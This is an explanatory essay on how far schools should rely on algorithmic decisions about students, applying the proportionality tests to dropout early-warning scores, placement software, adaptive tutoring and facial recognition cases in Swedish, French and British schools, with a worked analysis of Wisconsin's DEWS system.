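# Proportionality in AI-based education: how far schools should rely on algorithmic decisions about students

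## What algorithmic decisions about students are and how they are made

An algorithmic decision about a student is a decision about the student's course, support, grade or next task that software makes or that rests largely on the software's output. Schools and colleges use such software to identify students who may drop out, assign students to course levels and choose the next exercise in a maths program. Some of it applies a rule simple enough to work out with a calculator. Some uses a statistical model fitted to the records of thousands of former students, and newer products often include a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. How far a school should rely on any of this is a question of proportionality, meaning roughly whether the measure has a legitimate aim, works, and burdens students no more than necessary. The answer depends on how a student's school records lead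 to action that affects the student.

### From records to a score

*Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) divides algorithmic decision-making into measurement, model learning and action. Joel, an invented student, has just started tenth grade at an American high school. Last year he missed 14 of 180 school days and failed two courses.

Measurement happens before anyone looks at Joel. The school district, or the company that supplies its software, collects the same facts about former students and records whether each of them later dropped out, which is the outcome it wants to predict. Somebody has to choose that outcome, and while dropping out is fairly easy to define, "success" is not. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of college grades, which partly reflect biased grading and unequal access to study resources, yet a model is trained to predict them as if they were accurate.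 The inputs have similar problems. A model that counts grades in Advanced Placement courses (college-level classes taught in high school) disadvantages students whose schools offer none, who are more often in low-income districts.

Model learning means finding a formula that links the facts to the outcome among the former students. With invented weights, a very simple one might look like this:

z = −4 + 0.1 × (days absent) + 0.8 × (courses failed)

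risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts any value of z into a number between 0 and 1. For Joel, z is −4 + 1.4 + 1.6 = −1, so his risk score is 0.27, an estimated 27% chance of dropping out.

Real models usually have more inputs and are harder to interpret. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh, 2023) covers 62 papers that proposed algorithms for colleges and documents a shift from explicit rules towards neural networks, whose workings are difficult to explain. Twenty-eight of the papers used demographic data, and 27 used at least one protected attribute such as race, sex, age or disability. These are research proposals, so they are better evidence of what designers try than of what colleges use.

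### From a score to an action

Suppose Joel's district has set a threshold of 20%. Joel's score is above it, so the dashboard labels him "at risk". A classmate with the same absences but only one failed course scores 14% and is labelled "on track". An administrator, not the model, chose the threshold, perhaps because the counsellors have time for only so many students. If the administrator had chosen 30%, Joel would be labelled "on track" too, with the same record. Some systems use more than two labels. Connecticut's state tool, as UConn Today's *Using Student Data to Predict and Prevent High School Dropouts* describes it, identifies a level of support for every student. This makes the difference between neighbouring labels smaller but still requires cut-offs between the levels.

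A school can also use a threshold without a model. The standard American definition of chronic absence is missing at least 10% of school days. Diliberti, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Absenteeism Still a Struggle in 2024–2025*, estimated from a survey of district leaders that about 22% of US students met that definition that school year. Joel missed just under 8% of days, so this rule doesn't flag him, though the model does.

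The label has no effect until a person or the software responds to it, and nobody may ever open the dashboard. The questionnaire in the National Center for Education Statistics' *School Pulse Panel 2024-25 Data Collection* (2024), a federal survey of public schools, lists possible responses to a flag for poor attendance, including a notice to the parents, a staff meeting, an adult mentor, a referral to social services, and assignment to a dropout prevention program. The same 27% could lead to any of these very different responses for Joel.

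### The three main uses

Early-warning systems predict bad outcomes, such as failing a course, missing a lot of school or dropping out, weeks or years ahead. The usual inputs are attendance, grades and test scores, but the federal questionnaire also lists behavioural referrals, signs of mental health problems, frequent changes of address and contact with the criminal justice system. When the system flags a student, teachers, counsellors and administrators see the flag, but the student may never see it. What happens next is mostly up to staff, which makes these systems look harmless but also makes them hard to evaluate.

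Placement software assigns a student to a course level, track or programme, or recommends a placement to the person who decides. It predicts how the student would do there, for instance her chance of passing college-level maths without first taking a remedial course. An adviser or registrar may see the score, but the student sees only the resulting timetable. The consequences usually last a term or longer. If the software wrongly sends a student to the remedial course, she never gets to show that she would have passed the harder one, so her record doesn't reveal the error.

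Adaptive tutoring software makes decisions minute by minute, estimating whether a student has mastered a skill and choosing the next task or hint accordingly. *Out of Step* (2025), a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, gave teachers much the same definition. Often no adult reviews the estimate before it takes effect. Kizilcec and Lee point out that a program can skip a module it predicts the student already knows without notifying the student, who may not realise a decision was made. Each decision matters little, but a student may be subject to hundreds in a term.

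### Who decides

Software can have four degrees of control over a decision about a student. It *informs* when it shows Joel's counsellor the risk score and leaves the decision to her. It *recommends* when it proposes a particular response, such as a mentor. It *decides unless overruled* when it enrols Joel in a Monday support class and the counsellor has until Friday to cancel. It *decides alone* when the change takes effect without a person's involvement, as when a tutoring program moves Joel back to fractions.

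One system can operate at several of these degrees at once. Kizilcec and Lee describe ways of using a model that predicts applicants' success in college. Admissions officers could read every application and treat the prediction as one more piece of information, or they could read only the applications above a cut-off. In theory, the college could also automate the whole process. With a cut-off, officers judge the applicants above it with some help from the software, while the software alone decides the outcome for everyone below it.

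The official description of a system can also be wrong about how it is used day to day. If a counsellor with several hundred students approves every recommendation in a batch, the system is in effect making the decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence, makes this more likely. McConvey and colleagues found that the proposals for colleges were themselves moving towards automated decisions.

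### False alarms, missed cases and calibration

Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a student flagged as at risk who would have been fine without help. A missed case is a student not flagged who goes on to have the bad outcome. An older study of one American school district, which ASCD's *Dropouts Finding the Needles in the Haystack* describes, has real numbers for both. Of 17,735 ninth-graders, 6% dropped out, and 13,638 had none of the three risk factors that the researchers looked at. Treating any one risk factor as a flag, and scaling the district down to 100 students, gives this:

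| | Dropped out | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 18 (false alarms) | 23 |
| Not flagged | 1 (missed case) | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The flag identifies five of the six students who leave, which is impressive for such a simple rule, but 18 of the 23 students it flags do not leave. Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends almost entirely on what the school does when a student is flagged. Eighteen unnecessary phone calls home are a nuisance, but transferring 18 students to a different programme unnecessarily would do serious harm. Flagging only students with two risk factors would reduce the false alarms but would probably miss some of the five leavers the current rule identifies.

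Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The rule is right about 81 students in 100 (the 5 it correctly flags and the 76 it correctly leaves unflagged). A rule that flagged nobody would be right about 94, even though it would help no one.

Counting flagged students who stayed as false alarms assumes that they would have stayed anyway. Once a school acts on its flags, some of these students may have stayed because of what the school did, and the records alone cannot show which ones.

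Calibration is how closely the scores match actual outcomes. If software gives 100 students a score of 20%, about 20 of them should drop out. In the table, 5 of the 23 flagged students left (22%), compared with 1 of the other 77 (just over 1%). Software that displayed those two percentages would be perfectly calibrated for these students, even though 18 of its 23 flags would be false alarms. Software that displayed 60% for the flagged group would lead a counsellor to expect about 14 dropouts instead of 5. No one can see this error from the dashboard, so someone has to compare old scores with later outcomes. They have to do this separately for different groups of students, because scores can be right on average but too high for one group and too low for another.

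### Why a good prediction may not help

A risk score is a forecast. To decide what to do about Joel, the school also needs to know what help it can offer, whether that help would change anything, and what harm being singled out might do him. One school may have a mentor with a free hour. Another may have only a compulsory catch-up class that clashes with band practice, the reason Joel still comes to school. The same 27% score could justify acting in the first school and leaving Joel alone in the second.

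What matters for the decision is a difference:

benefit of acting = risk without help − risk with help

A risk model estimates the first term at best. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mentoring would lower Joel's risk from 27% to 26% and the classmate's from 14% to 4%. Even if its predictions were perfect, a school that ranks students by risk would give its one mentor to Joel and lower his risk by one percentage point, when the same mentor could have lowered the classmate's by ten.

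Published accuracy figures therefore don't show whether predictions help students. In *Beyond Grades*, Anido-Rifón (2026) trained a model on 4,230 student-course records to predict five things during the semester, including missing assignments, procrastination and exam performance. The model fit the data remarkably well, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. To find out whether students do better when lecturers see the forecasts, a university would have to give the forecasts to some lecturers and not others, ideally at random, and compare how their students did.

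Comparing schools that happen to use a system with schools that do not gives only weak evidence of the system's effect. According to Frontline Education's *Student Engagement & Attendance*, a supplier's survey, 14% of students are chronically absent in districts that track early-warning indicators, against 21% in districts that do not. The tracking may help, but districts with more staff and money may also be more likely both to track indicators and to have good attendance, which would produce a gap even if the tracking did nothing. Wisconsin's statewide dropout system is one of the few that researchers have studied with more than such comparisons.

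### How common these systems are

Algorithmic decisions about students are common in the United States. *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (Education Research Report, 2025) reproduces official findings that 62% of public schools used a universal screening tool to identify students at risk. The survey question gave early-warning systems as an example but did not separate predictive models from simple rules, so the share of schools with anything like Joel's risk score is unknown and presumably lower.

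*Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey of 1,006 teachers of grades 6 to 12 about the 2023–24 school year. Sixty-nine percent said their school used adaptive learning technology, and 65% said their school or district used software that tracks each student's performance across several sources. Fifty-five percent said student data was used to predict who might drop out or who was ready for college. One in five reported predictions of which students would commit a crime or an act of violence. These figures are approximate because teachers may not know about all the software their district uses.

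Surveys of "AI use" count more than decisions about students. Education Week (2026) reports that 34% of teachers used AI tools in their work in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports 85% for the 2024–25 school year, but it counted any teacher who picked at least one use from a list. The most common use was developing curriculum and content, at 69%, which is not a decision about a student. Using grading tools, at 45%, comes much closer to one.

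Outside the United States, numbers are harder to find. The Emirati newspaper article *«إنذار ذكي» لرصد تعثر الطلبة الأكاديمي في مدارس خاصة* (Bayoumi, 2026) describes private schools that have adopted "smart alert" programmes to detect students who are struggling academically, but it does not establish how many schools have done so.

A conventional early-warning model needs columns of numbers, but a language model can take in an essay or a counsellor's notes and return a grade, a page of feedback or a suggested reading group. It may do this without producing an explicit risk score or using a threshold that anyone at the school chose. In that case, the school can check calibration only if it keeps its own record of how the suggestions turned out.

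Suppliers can also add AI features to tools that schools already use, without being asked. In *Hand in Hand*, 24% of teachers said that a supplier had done this automatically. Apfel (2026), in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works*, quotes Matt Moyer, an elementary school principal in Pennsylvania, who said that some of the school's existing tools had AI in them "that we simply hadn't been told about". A product that a district tested carefully before buying may therefore change within the school year. Apfel also reports on a review of ten suppliers by EdReports, a nonprofit that evaluates teaching materials. Only one of the ten had third-party evidence that its AI features improved educational outcomes. The ten were hand-picked and are not a sample of the market, though four were among the country's ten largest publishers of such materials.

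## What the proportionality principle requires

Proportionality is a principle for judging measures that burden people for the sake of some goal. Courts developed it to limit what governments may do to citizens, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has since applied it to AI. A measure is proportionate only if it has a legitimate aim and passes the tests of suitability, necessity and balance. A system that works very well can therefore still be disproportionate, as can a harmless one that achieves nothing.

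### The four tests

Suppose Joel's district wants to enrol every student its risk model flags in the compulsory catch-up class, the one that clashes with band practice.

The district must have a legitimate aim, and its stated aim must be its real one. Keeping students in school until they graduate is a legitimate aim, but improving the district's published graduation rate by moving weak students to a programme that the statistics leave out is not, even if the district uses the same software and scores.

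Suitability means that the measure actually advances its aim, compared with doing nothing. Courts usually accept even a modest contribution. Prediction software can still fail this test, since an accurate risk score doesn't help Joel unless the class lowers his risk. A school also can't rely on the supplier's assurance that the software is suitable. Menéndez González and Syrrakos (2024), in *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State*, give the example of the British Home Office, which used an American testing company's voice recognition to identify cheating in English tests. The Home Office never directly examined whether the technology was suitable, which they say led to the mistaken deportation of thousands of people.

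Necessity means that no less intrusive measure would serve the aim as well. Testing this means comparing the measure with the alternatives, including those that involve no software. "Intrusive" covers whatever the measure takes from students, such as privacy, time, choice or reputation. If a voluntary mentor would keep as many students in school as the compulsory class, the class is unnecessary even if it works well.

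A measure that passes the earlier tests must also pass the test of balance, because even the least intrusive measure that works may burden students more than its benefits justify. If the class keeps one student in school for every 23 it enrols, the district has to decide whether one graduation is worth 23 lost electives. Where a milder option would achieve part of the aim, the fair comparison is between the stricter measure's extra benefit and its extra burden. If mentoring would keep one student in school and the class would keep two, the district has to decide whether keeping one more student justifies the extra burden of the class.

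The burden of proof is on the school. Menéndez González and Syrrakos describe the principle as promoting a "culture of justification", in which decision-makers owe substantive reasons to the people they affect. A district has not shown that there is no alternative if it has never looked for one.

### From German courts to UNESCO

In the late nineteenth century, Prussian administrative courts began to limit the police to measures needed to avert a danger. West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later made the idea part of constitutional law. In a 1958 case, Bavaria had refused a pharmacist a licence because the area already had enough pharmacies. The court agreed that public health was important, but held that Bavaria could protect it by milder means than keeping qualified people out of the trade.

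The principle then spread through European law. *When the Kids Aren't Alright*, Mobilio's chapter on facial recognition in schools, traces the EU version to Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the principle to mean that a measure must be appropriate for achieving a legitimate objective and go no further than necessary. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, permits interference with private life only where it is "necessary in a democratic society".

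The Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection* applies Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights to AI in education. Any interference with privacy must be lawful, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The Council is stricter about profiling. It wants states to prohibit automated profiling of children, including to predict their behaviour, unless the child's best interests or an overriding public interest justifies it and the law provides safeguards. Joel's risk score appears to fit that description, so on this view his district would have to argue for an exception to a ban.

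UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. Unlike the Charter and the Convention, it is voluntary, so no student can sue a school for ignoring it. But two of its paragraphs explicitly apply proportionality to the decision to use AI.

### Paragraphs 25 and 26

Paragraph 25 says that AI technologies do not necessarily make people or the environment flourish, so a system deserves no presumption in its favour merely because it is new or advanced. Its central rule is that no process in the life cycle of an AI system may "exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims or objectives". UNESCO defines the life cycle broadly, from research and design through to shutting the system down. A district that collects thousands of old student records to train a model therefore has to justify doing so before the model has flagged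 anyone. Where harm to individuals, communities or society is possible, the paragraph also calls for risk assessment and preventive measures.

UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that negotiators had not agreed on the wording of paragraph 25 by the end of their April session, so they left it in brackets. In June the states that had proposed amendments withdrew them, and the meeting approved the original text.

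Paragraph 26 sets three conditions. The AI method must be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim. It must not infringe the Recommendation's foundational values, and in particular must not violate or abuse human rights. It must also suit the context and have "rigorous scientific foundations". The last condition makes the suitability test stricter than the one courts usually apply. A supplier's model that infers boredom from students' faces would have trouble meeting it, since Mobilio describes detecting emotions with certainty as largely unachievable.

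The condition about human rights is less absolute than it looks, because paragraph 11 allows restrictions on those rights that have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A restriction that meets these tests is presumably not a violation, so a school has to apply them before it can know whether it has violated a right.

The most important change from the earlier text is at the start of the paragraph. The expert group's 2020 draft, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, required justification only for "the choice of an AI method". A college could have met that requirement by explaining why it preferred a simple statistical model to a neural network, without explaining why it needed either. The adopted version covers "the choice to use AI systems and which AI method to use". Joel's district therefore has to explain why it needs a predictive model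 at all, when its counsellors could work from a list of students who have missed 10% of school days. If it does need one, it also has to explain why it chose this model, with these inputs. The three conditions still refer only to "the AI method chosen", but the sensible reading is that they apply to both choices, since otherwise the added words would have no effect.

### Reversibility

The draft also required a human to make the final decision only in matters of life and death, which would have exempted practically everything a school does. The adopted paragraph 26 extends "final human determination" to decisions whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse". Paragraph 40 uses a similar criterion for explanations. UNESCO wants a meaningful explanation to accompany the decision when an AI application affects someone in a way that is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk.

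Reversibility is how easily and completely a wrong decision can be undone. Changing the entry in the database is usually the easy part. A rough way to think about the harm from a mistake is:

harm = (harm per week × weeks until someone corrects it) + harm that remains afterwards

The harm from a wrong algorithmic decision depends partly on how easily its effects can be undone. When a tutoring program wrongly moves a student back to fractions, he may be bored for twenty minutes before his correct answers move him forward again. If software wrongly places him in remedial maths, a registrar can move him in the first week, when he has little to catch up on. The change takes the same five minutes at the end of the year, but by then he has missed the course that the next one builds on and may no longer have time to reach calculus before he graduates. Labels can also have lasting effects, because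 a teacher may still remember that a student was marked "at risk" after the label is deleted from a dashboard.

How long a student stays in the wrong remedial placement depends on whether anybody notices the error. It doesn't show up in the student's record, so the placement may run its full length even though the rules allow a transfer at any time. An appeals process makes a decision reversible in practice only if people know about it.

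UNESCO's Recommendation calls for human determination when a decision's effects are hard to reverse, which affects how much control a school may give the software. A person still makes the decision if the software only informs or recommends, but not if it decides alone. A harder case is when software enrols a student on Monday and a counsellor has until Friday to cancel. If the counsellor does nothing, the software has made the decision, so this arrangement seems to fall short of UNESCO's standard for placements that are hard to undo. The Recommendation does not settle who judges whether an effect is hard to reverse. It also does not define what a person has to do for the determination to count as human, so a school could meet the wording by having someone sign off on the software's decision.

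### Related principles, and where they disagree

People often use "proportionate" loosely for any sensible approach to risk. Several established approaches overlap with the proportionality principle but can give different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Joel's school has 23 flagged students and two ways of helping them, either of which would keep two students in school who would otherwise leave. The compulsory class costs $20,000, and mentors, whom students may turn down, cost $50,000. An economist values the loss of an elective at $500 per student, which adds $11,500 to the cost of the class.

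| Approach | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Which option has the greatest total gain after costs? | The class, by $18,500 |
| Precautionary principle | Could the measure do serious harm that no one has ruled out? | Not the class, until there is evidence that it does not push students out |
| Data minimisation | Does the school process more personal data than its purpose needs? | No objection to either, as both use the same records |
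| Risk-based regulation | Which risk category does this use of software belong to? | Either, once the school and supplier meet the duties for that category |
| Proportionality | Would something less intrusive work as well? | The mentors |

Cost-benefit analysis does count the lost electives, and if the economist valued each at $1,400, the analysis would favour the mentors. But a large enough saving can always outweigh a burden on students in such an analysis, whereas under necessity the saving doesn't count in the class's favour at all unless saving money is part of the aim. Still, few courts would expect a school to choose mentors at a hundred times the price, and how much extra it must pay to spare its students that burden is disputed.

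The precautionary principle applies when evidence is limited and the possible harm is serious. It can support waiting to act on dropout flags, but it can also support acting on them now, because dropping out is a serious harm too.

Data minimisation comes closest to proportionality. The Council of Europe defines it as keeping data processing adequate, relevant and not excessive for its purpose, which is roughly necessity applied to data. It does not help Joel, because he is complaining about losing band practice, not about who has seen his attendance record. Risk-based regulation, such as the EU AI Act, sorts software by type of use before anyone looks at a particular school. That makes it easier to administer, but a system can meet every requirement for its category and still be more than a particular school needs.

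### Facial recognition in schools

The clearest applications of these tests in schools concern facial recognition. The systems identified students and did not predict anything about them, but two of the cases led to detailed written reasons, which most risk scores lack.

#### Skellefteå

In a three-week trial at Anderstorp upper secondary school in northern Sweden, a camera filmed 22 students as they entered a classroom, and software matched their faces to stored photographs to record attendance. Guardians gave explicit consent, students could opt out, and the data stayed on an offline computer in a locked cabinet.

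The board argued that manual registration took 10 minutes a lesson and that the cameras would save the school 17,280 hours a year. That figure implies about 104,000 lessons a year and a system that takes no staff time, so it is best read as an upper limit. The board also argued that manual registers contained errors and that facial recognition met the law's requirements and the project's purpose better than the other methods it had tried.

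In *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, rejected a trial that used cameras to check school attendance. The aim was acceptable, since Swedish schools have a legal duty to follow up absence. But the authority found that schools can check attendance in ways that intrude less on students, so the cameras were unnecessary and therefore disproportionate under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The trial's small scale made no difference, because the regulation has no exemption for pilots. Consent did not justify the cameras either, because students depend on the school for their grades and future opportunities and so could not freely refuse.

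Datainspektionen, now called IMY, fined the board 200,000 kronor and warned it against continuing, as IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) announced. *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, puts the fine at 2% of the maximum for a public body. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reports that the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm rejected the board's appeal because the consent was not voluntary.

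The authority's reasoning on necessity is quite short and does not answer the claim that manual registers were less accurate. If the cameras were more accurate, a roll call would not serve the aim as well. The decision is still coherent because of the standard it quotes from the GDPR's preamble, under which an organisation may process personal data only if it can't achieve its purpose satisfactorily by other methods. The alternative therefore only has to be good enough. The authority could also have questioned suitability, because the board conceded in its own documents that the camera needed a clear view of every student and that a headscarf or other head covering could make identification fail.

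#### Nice and Marseille

In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur launched a trial of facial recognition gates at two French high schools, with the technology company Cisco. In a written question to the interior minister, *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*, the member of parliament Mélenchon put the number of volunteers at about a hundred of the schools' roughly one thousand students. The plan also included tracking people's movements, even those of visitors the system had not identified.

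France's data protection authority, the CNIL, opposed the trial of facial recognition at high school entrances, and the trial never ran. AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) quotes the CNIL's finding that the system was neither necessary nor proportionate for making entry smoother and safer. Mobilio recounts that the CNIL pointed to much less invasive means, such as badges.

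In *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020), the administrative court in Marseille annulled the regional council's decision to start a trial of biometric entry checks in schools. A digital-rights group had brought the case with a human-rights league and a parents' federation. One ground was unrelated to proportionality. The region had no power to start the trial because supervising students is the job of head teachers. The other ground was that the trial breached the GDPR's ban on processing biometric data without a valid exception. A signed form did not guarantee free consent, because the students were under the schools' authority. The region had also neither shown nor argued that quicker and safer entry checks were a public-interest ground for the processing, or that badges, with video surveillance if needed, would not be effective enough. The system therefore failed the tests of legitimate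 aim, as the exception defines it, and necessity, because the region had not argued for either.

Biometric Update's *French regulator clarifies facial recognition position* reports that the CNIL gave a voluntary trial at the Nice Carnival as an example of acceptable use of facial recognition, and schools as an example of unacceptable use. A likely reason is that carnival visitors can refuse without consequences, while students are much less free to refuse because they have to come back every morning.

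#### British canteens

Schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, used facial recognition to take lunch payments from students' accounts. The council paused the scheme after the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, intervened in October 2021. Mobilio, a scholar applying the necessity requirement, considers such systems disproportionate because prepaid cards would serve the same purpose, but this was not the council's reason for pausing the scheme.

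In July 2024 the regulator reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had been using the technology in its canteen since March 2023. The school had not carried out the impact assessment that the law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. This was a procedural failure at a stage before any of the four tests. Without an assessment, the school had no written reasoning to examine about whether the technology was necessary.

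The failures on necessity were easy to find because everyone knows how well a roll call, a badge or a lunch card works. The systems also used biometric data, which European law protects especially strongly. A risk model built on grades and attendance records the school already holds is a harder case. The obvious alternative is a simple rule, and deciding whether the rule works as well as the model requires evidence about both.

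### Objections and replies

#### Balance compares things that have no common measure

Teachers' hours and a child's privacy are not measured in the same units. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared weighing such things against each other to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Critics argue that if there is no common scale, a judge who claims to balance them is only expressing a preference.

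The German legal theorist Robert Alexy, probably the best-known defender of balancing, answers that we compare degrees of importance. We can grade the interference with a right as light, moderate or serious, and grade the reasons for the measure the same way. Saving ten minutes of a teacher's time is a minor gain and filming children's faces every day is a serious intrusion, so few people need a common unit to judge that the filming is disproportionate. This answer is convincing when the grades are far apart. In close cases, the disagreement is entirely about the grades, and one reasonable person can grade the label on Joel's file as a light interference while another grades it as serious. Defenders can add that the necessity test often settles a case before anyone has to balance, as it did for Datainspektionen.

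#### The result depends on how narrowly one describes the aim

A roll call is enough if the aim is "to know who is in class", but if the aim is "to identify every student automatically, without using lesson time", only something very like the camera will do, and it passes the necessity test by definition. The Skellefteå board moved towards the second kind of aim when it judged the alternatives partly against the purpose of its own project. Menéndez González and Syrrakos make the related complaint that giving priority to saving money stretches the idea of a legitimate goal until efficiency looks like a public value in itself.

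A defender can reply that a narrow aim makes the necessity test easier to pass but the balance test harder. Few people would object to a fairly heavy burden if it were the only way to keep students from dropping out, but saving ten minutes a lesson justifies far less. This reply holds as long as the school has to describe its aim the same way in both tests. A school that uses the narrow aim for necessity and the broad one for balance will pass both, so reviewers should check for that switch. Writing the aim down before talking to any suppliers also helps.

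#### The test looks at one student and misses harm to groups

In the earlier district table, 18 in every 100 students were flagged by mistake. Suppose each false alarm leads to a phone call home expressing mild concern, and 14 of the 18 families belong to the same minority. Each call is a small burden, but together the calls may lead that community to believe the school expects its children to fail. A proportionality test applied to one student at a time would not detect this effect.

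Menéndez González and Syrrakos argue that proportionality focuses on the individual and is poorly suited to technology that operates at scale. They cite the criticism of *Bridges*, a 2020 case about police use of live facial recognition in Wales. The Court of Appeal held that a negligible effect on one passer-by did not become weightier because the cameras had also scanned many others. The claimant, Ed Bridges, won on other grounds.

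Defenders can point out that the four tests don't restrict "those affected" to one person, and that paragraph 25 explicitly includes communities. A district deciding whether to adopt a system can and should add up the effects. Regulators can ask for this in advance, as in IMY's *Yttrande över förslag om ändring i Skolverkets föreskrifter (SKOLFS 2011:142)*, which calls on the Swedish schools agency to assess the proportionality of any new processing of children's data that its proposed rules could lead to. The objection still largely holds in court, where the claimant is usually one person with one complaint, so discrimination law has to address some of these combined effects.

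#### It can bless a bad system by trimming it

Menéndez González and Syrrakos ask whether proportionality has legitimised invasive technologies by adding safeguards, even where the technology violates the core of the right to privacy. For example, when someone challenges an intrusive system, the authority can order changes and let a smaller version continue with official approval.

In a case about ordinary cameras at Aspudden school in Stockholm, the regulator reduced surveillance without banning it. IMY (2023) found that the city's education board had breached the data minimisation rule, among others, for more than five years, and fined it 800,000 kronor. But the authority also accepted part of the surveillance, as indicated by the title of *Camera surveillance during daytime is justified at Swedish school to prevent fires* (2023), from the EU's board of data protection authorities (EDPB).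 Whether this outcome is a defect depends on one's view of the remaining cameras. If they do prevent fires, the students kept most of the protection with less surveillance, which is the purpose of the principle.

For systems that are bad at any scale, defenders of proportionality rely on absolute limits. The EU Charter protects the essence of each right from any limitation, however useful, and UNESCO rules out AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The necessity test can also lead a school to conclude that it should use no system at all. A school is most likely to reach that conclusion before it signs a contract. Once it is discussing which hours the cameras run, or whether the threshold should be 20% or 30%, it has usually stopped considering doing without the system.

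## Early-warning alerts: do they work, and would something simpler do?

An early-warning system is suitable if its alerts help students, and necessary if no less intrusive way of directing help would do as well. Wisconsin has evidence on both questions because its education department scored nearly every middle-school student for about a decade and shared its data and models with researchers. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) compared the scores of roughly 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time.

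### How Wisconsin's system worked

The Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) had a legitimate aim. About 6,000 students a year were dropping out of Wisconsin's public schools, according to the state Department of Public Instruction's fact sheet *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. There was also a wide racial gap in graduation rates, with over 94% of White students graduating on time in 2019–20, compared with 75% of Black students.

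In 2011, before it turned to software, the department requested $20 million for grants to struggling districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*. The governor cut the money from the budget, and in 2012 the department began piloting DEWS.

The system used more than 40 facts about each student and their surroundings. Those about the student included attendance, state test scores, suspensions, changes of school, race, sex, disability and family income. Those about the student's surroundings included the size of the year group, its average test scores and the percentage of its students who were not White. Every year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent year groups with known graduation results. Those results take years to arrive, so the model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21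 was trained on data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

The output was an estimated probability of graduating on time, so a low score meant high risk, the reverse of Joel's risk score. Each score had a margin of error, about 0.03 for almost everyone. The department compared the score and its margin with a threshold of 0.785:

- High risk: the score plus the margin is below 0.785 (a score under about 0.755).
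- Low risk: the score minus the margin is above 0.785 (a score over about 0.815).
- Moderate risk: anything in between.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction chose its threshold of 0.785 to balance the number of students in each category, a choice unrelated to the point at which help starts to be useful. On its web page *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the department told schools they could set their own threshold and should treat the score as "a starting point for inquiry". Counsellors mainly used the labels to sort new ninth-graders. The department recommended, but did not require, that they attend to high-risk students first.

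### How often the alerts were wrong

The labels did separate students by risk. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. A typical grade has about 65,000 students, and DEWS labelled about 11% of them high risk and 6% moderate. Taking the high-risk rate as 70%, the numbers for one grade come out roughly like this:

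| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 7,150 | 5,000 | 2,150 |
| Moderate risk | 3,900 | 3,240 | 660 |
| Low risk | 53,950 | 52,330 | 1,620 |

About 5,000 of the 7,150 high-risk labels were false alarms. The high-risk label also missed about half of the students it was meant to find, since 2,280 of the 4,430 who did not graduate on time were labeled moderate or low risk. The 4,430 are 7% of the grade, compared with about 10% statewide, and the difference may be partly due to students who had too little data for a score. Some of the students who did not graduate on time took longer than four years rather than dropping out.

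A better model would reduce both kinds of error, but probably not by much, because DEWS already ranked students fairly well. Given one student who graduated on time and one who did not, its scores put the two in the right order about 80% of the time.

Calibration was much worse. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating. They call this error benign because the scores still ranked students correctly. The error is harmless for a counsellor who works down a list, but a teacher who takes a score of 0.6 literally will be too pessimistic about that student.

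### Two findings about race

The Markup reported that when DEWS predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong at significantly higher rates for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. Perdomo and colleagues found a bias that seems to go in the opposite direction. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, scores were around 0.35 for White students and closer to 0.6 for non-White students. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, although both groups were equally at risk.

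Both findings can be true. Suppose a district has 1,000 White and 1,000 non-White students. In this district, 100 of the White students and 400 of the non-White students are struggling, and 80% of those struggling students graduate. The other students are on course, and 97% of them graduate. DEWS labels all the struggling students high risk, with the scores that Perdomo and colleagues found.

| | White | Non-White |
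|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 100 | 400 |
| Labelled high risk but graduated | 80 | 320 |
| All graduates | 953 | 902 |
| Share of graduates labelled high risk | 8% | 35% |
| Score of each high-risk student | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Among students who go on to graduate, non-White students are about four times as likely as White students to have been labelled high-risk, because more of the non-White students are struggling. Yet if counsellors have time for only 100 students and start with the lowest scores, all 100 will be White. That order is unfair because the scores underestimate all struggling students' chances of graduating, and White students' chances most of all.

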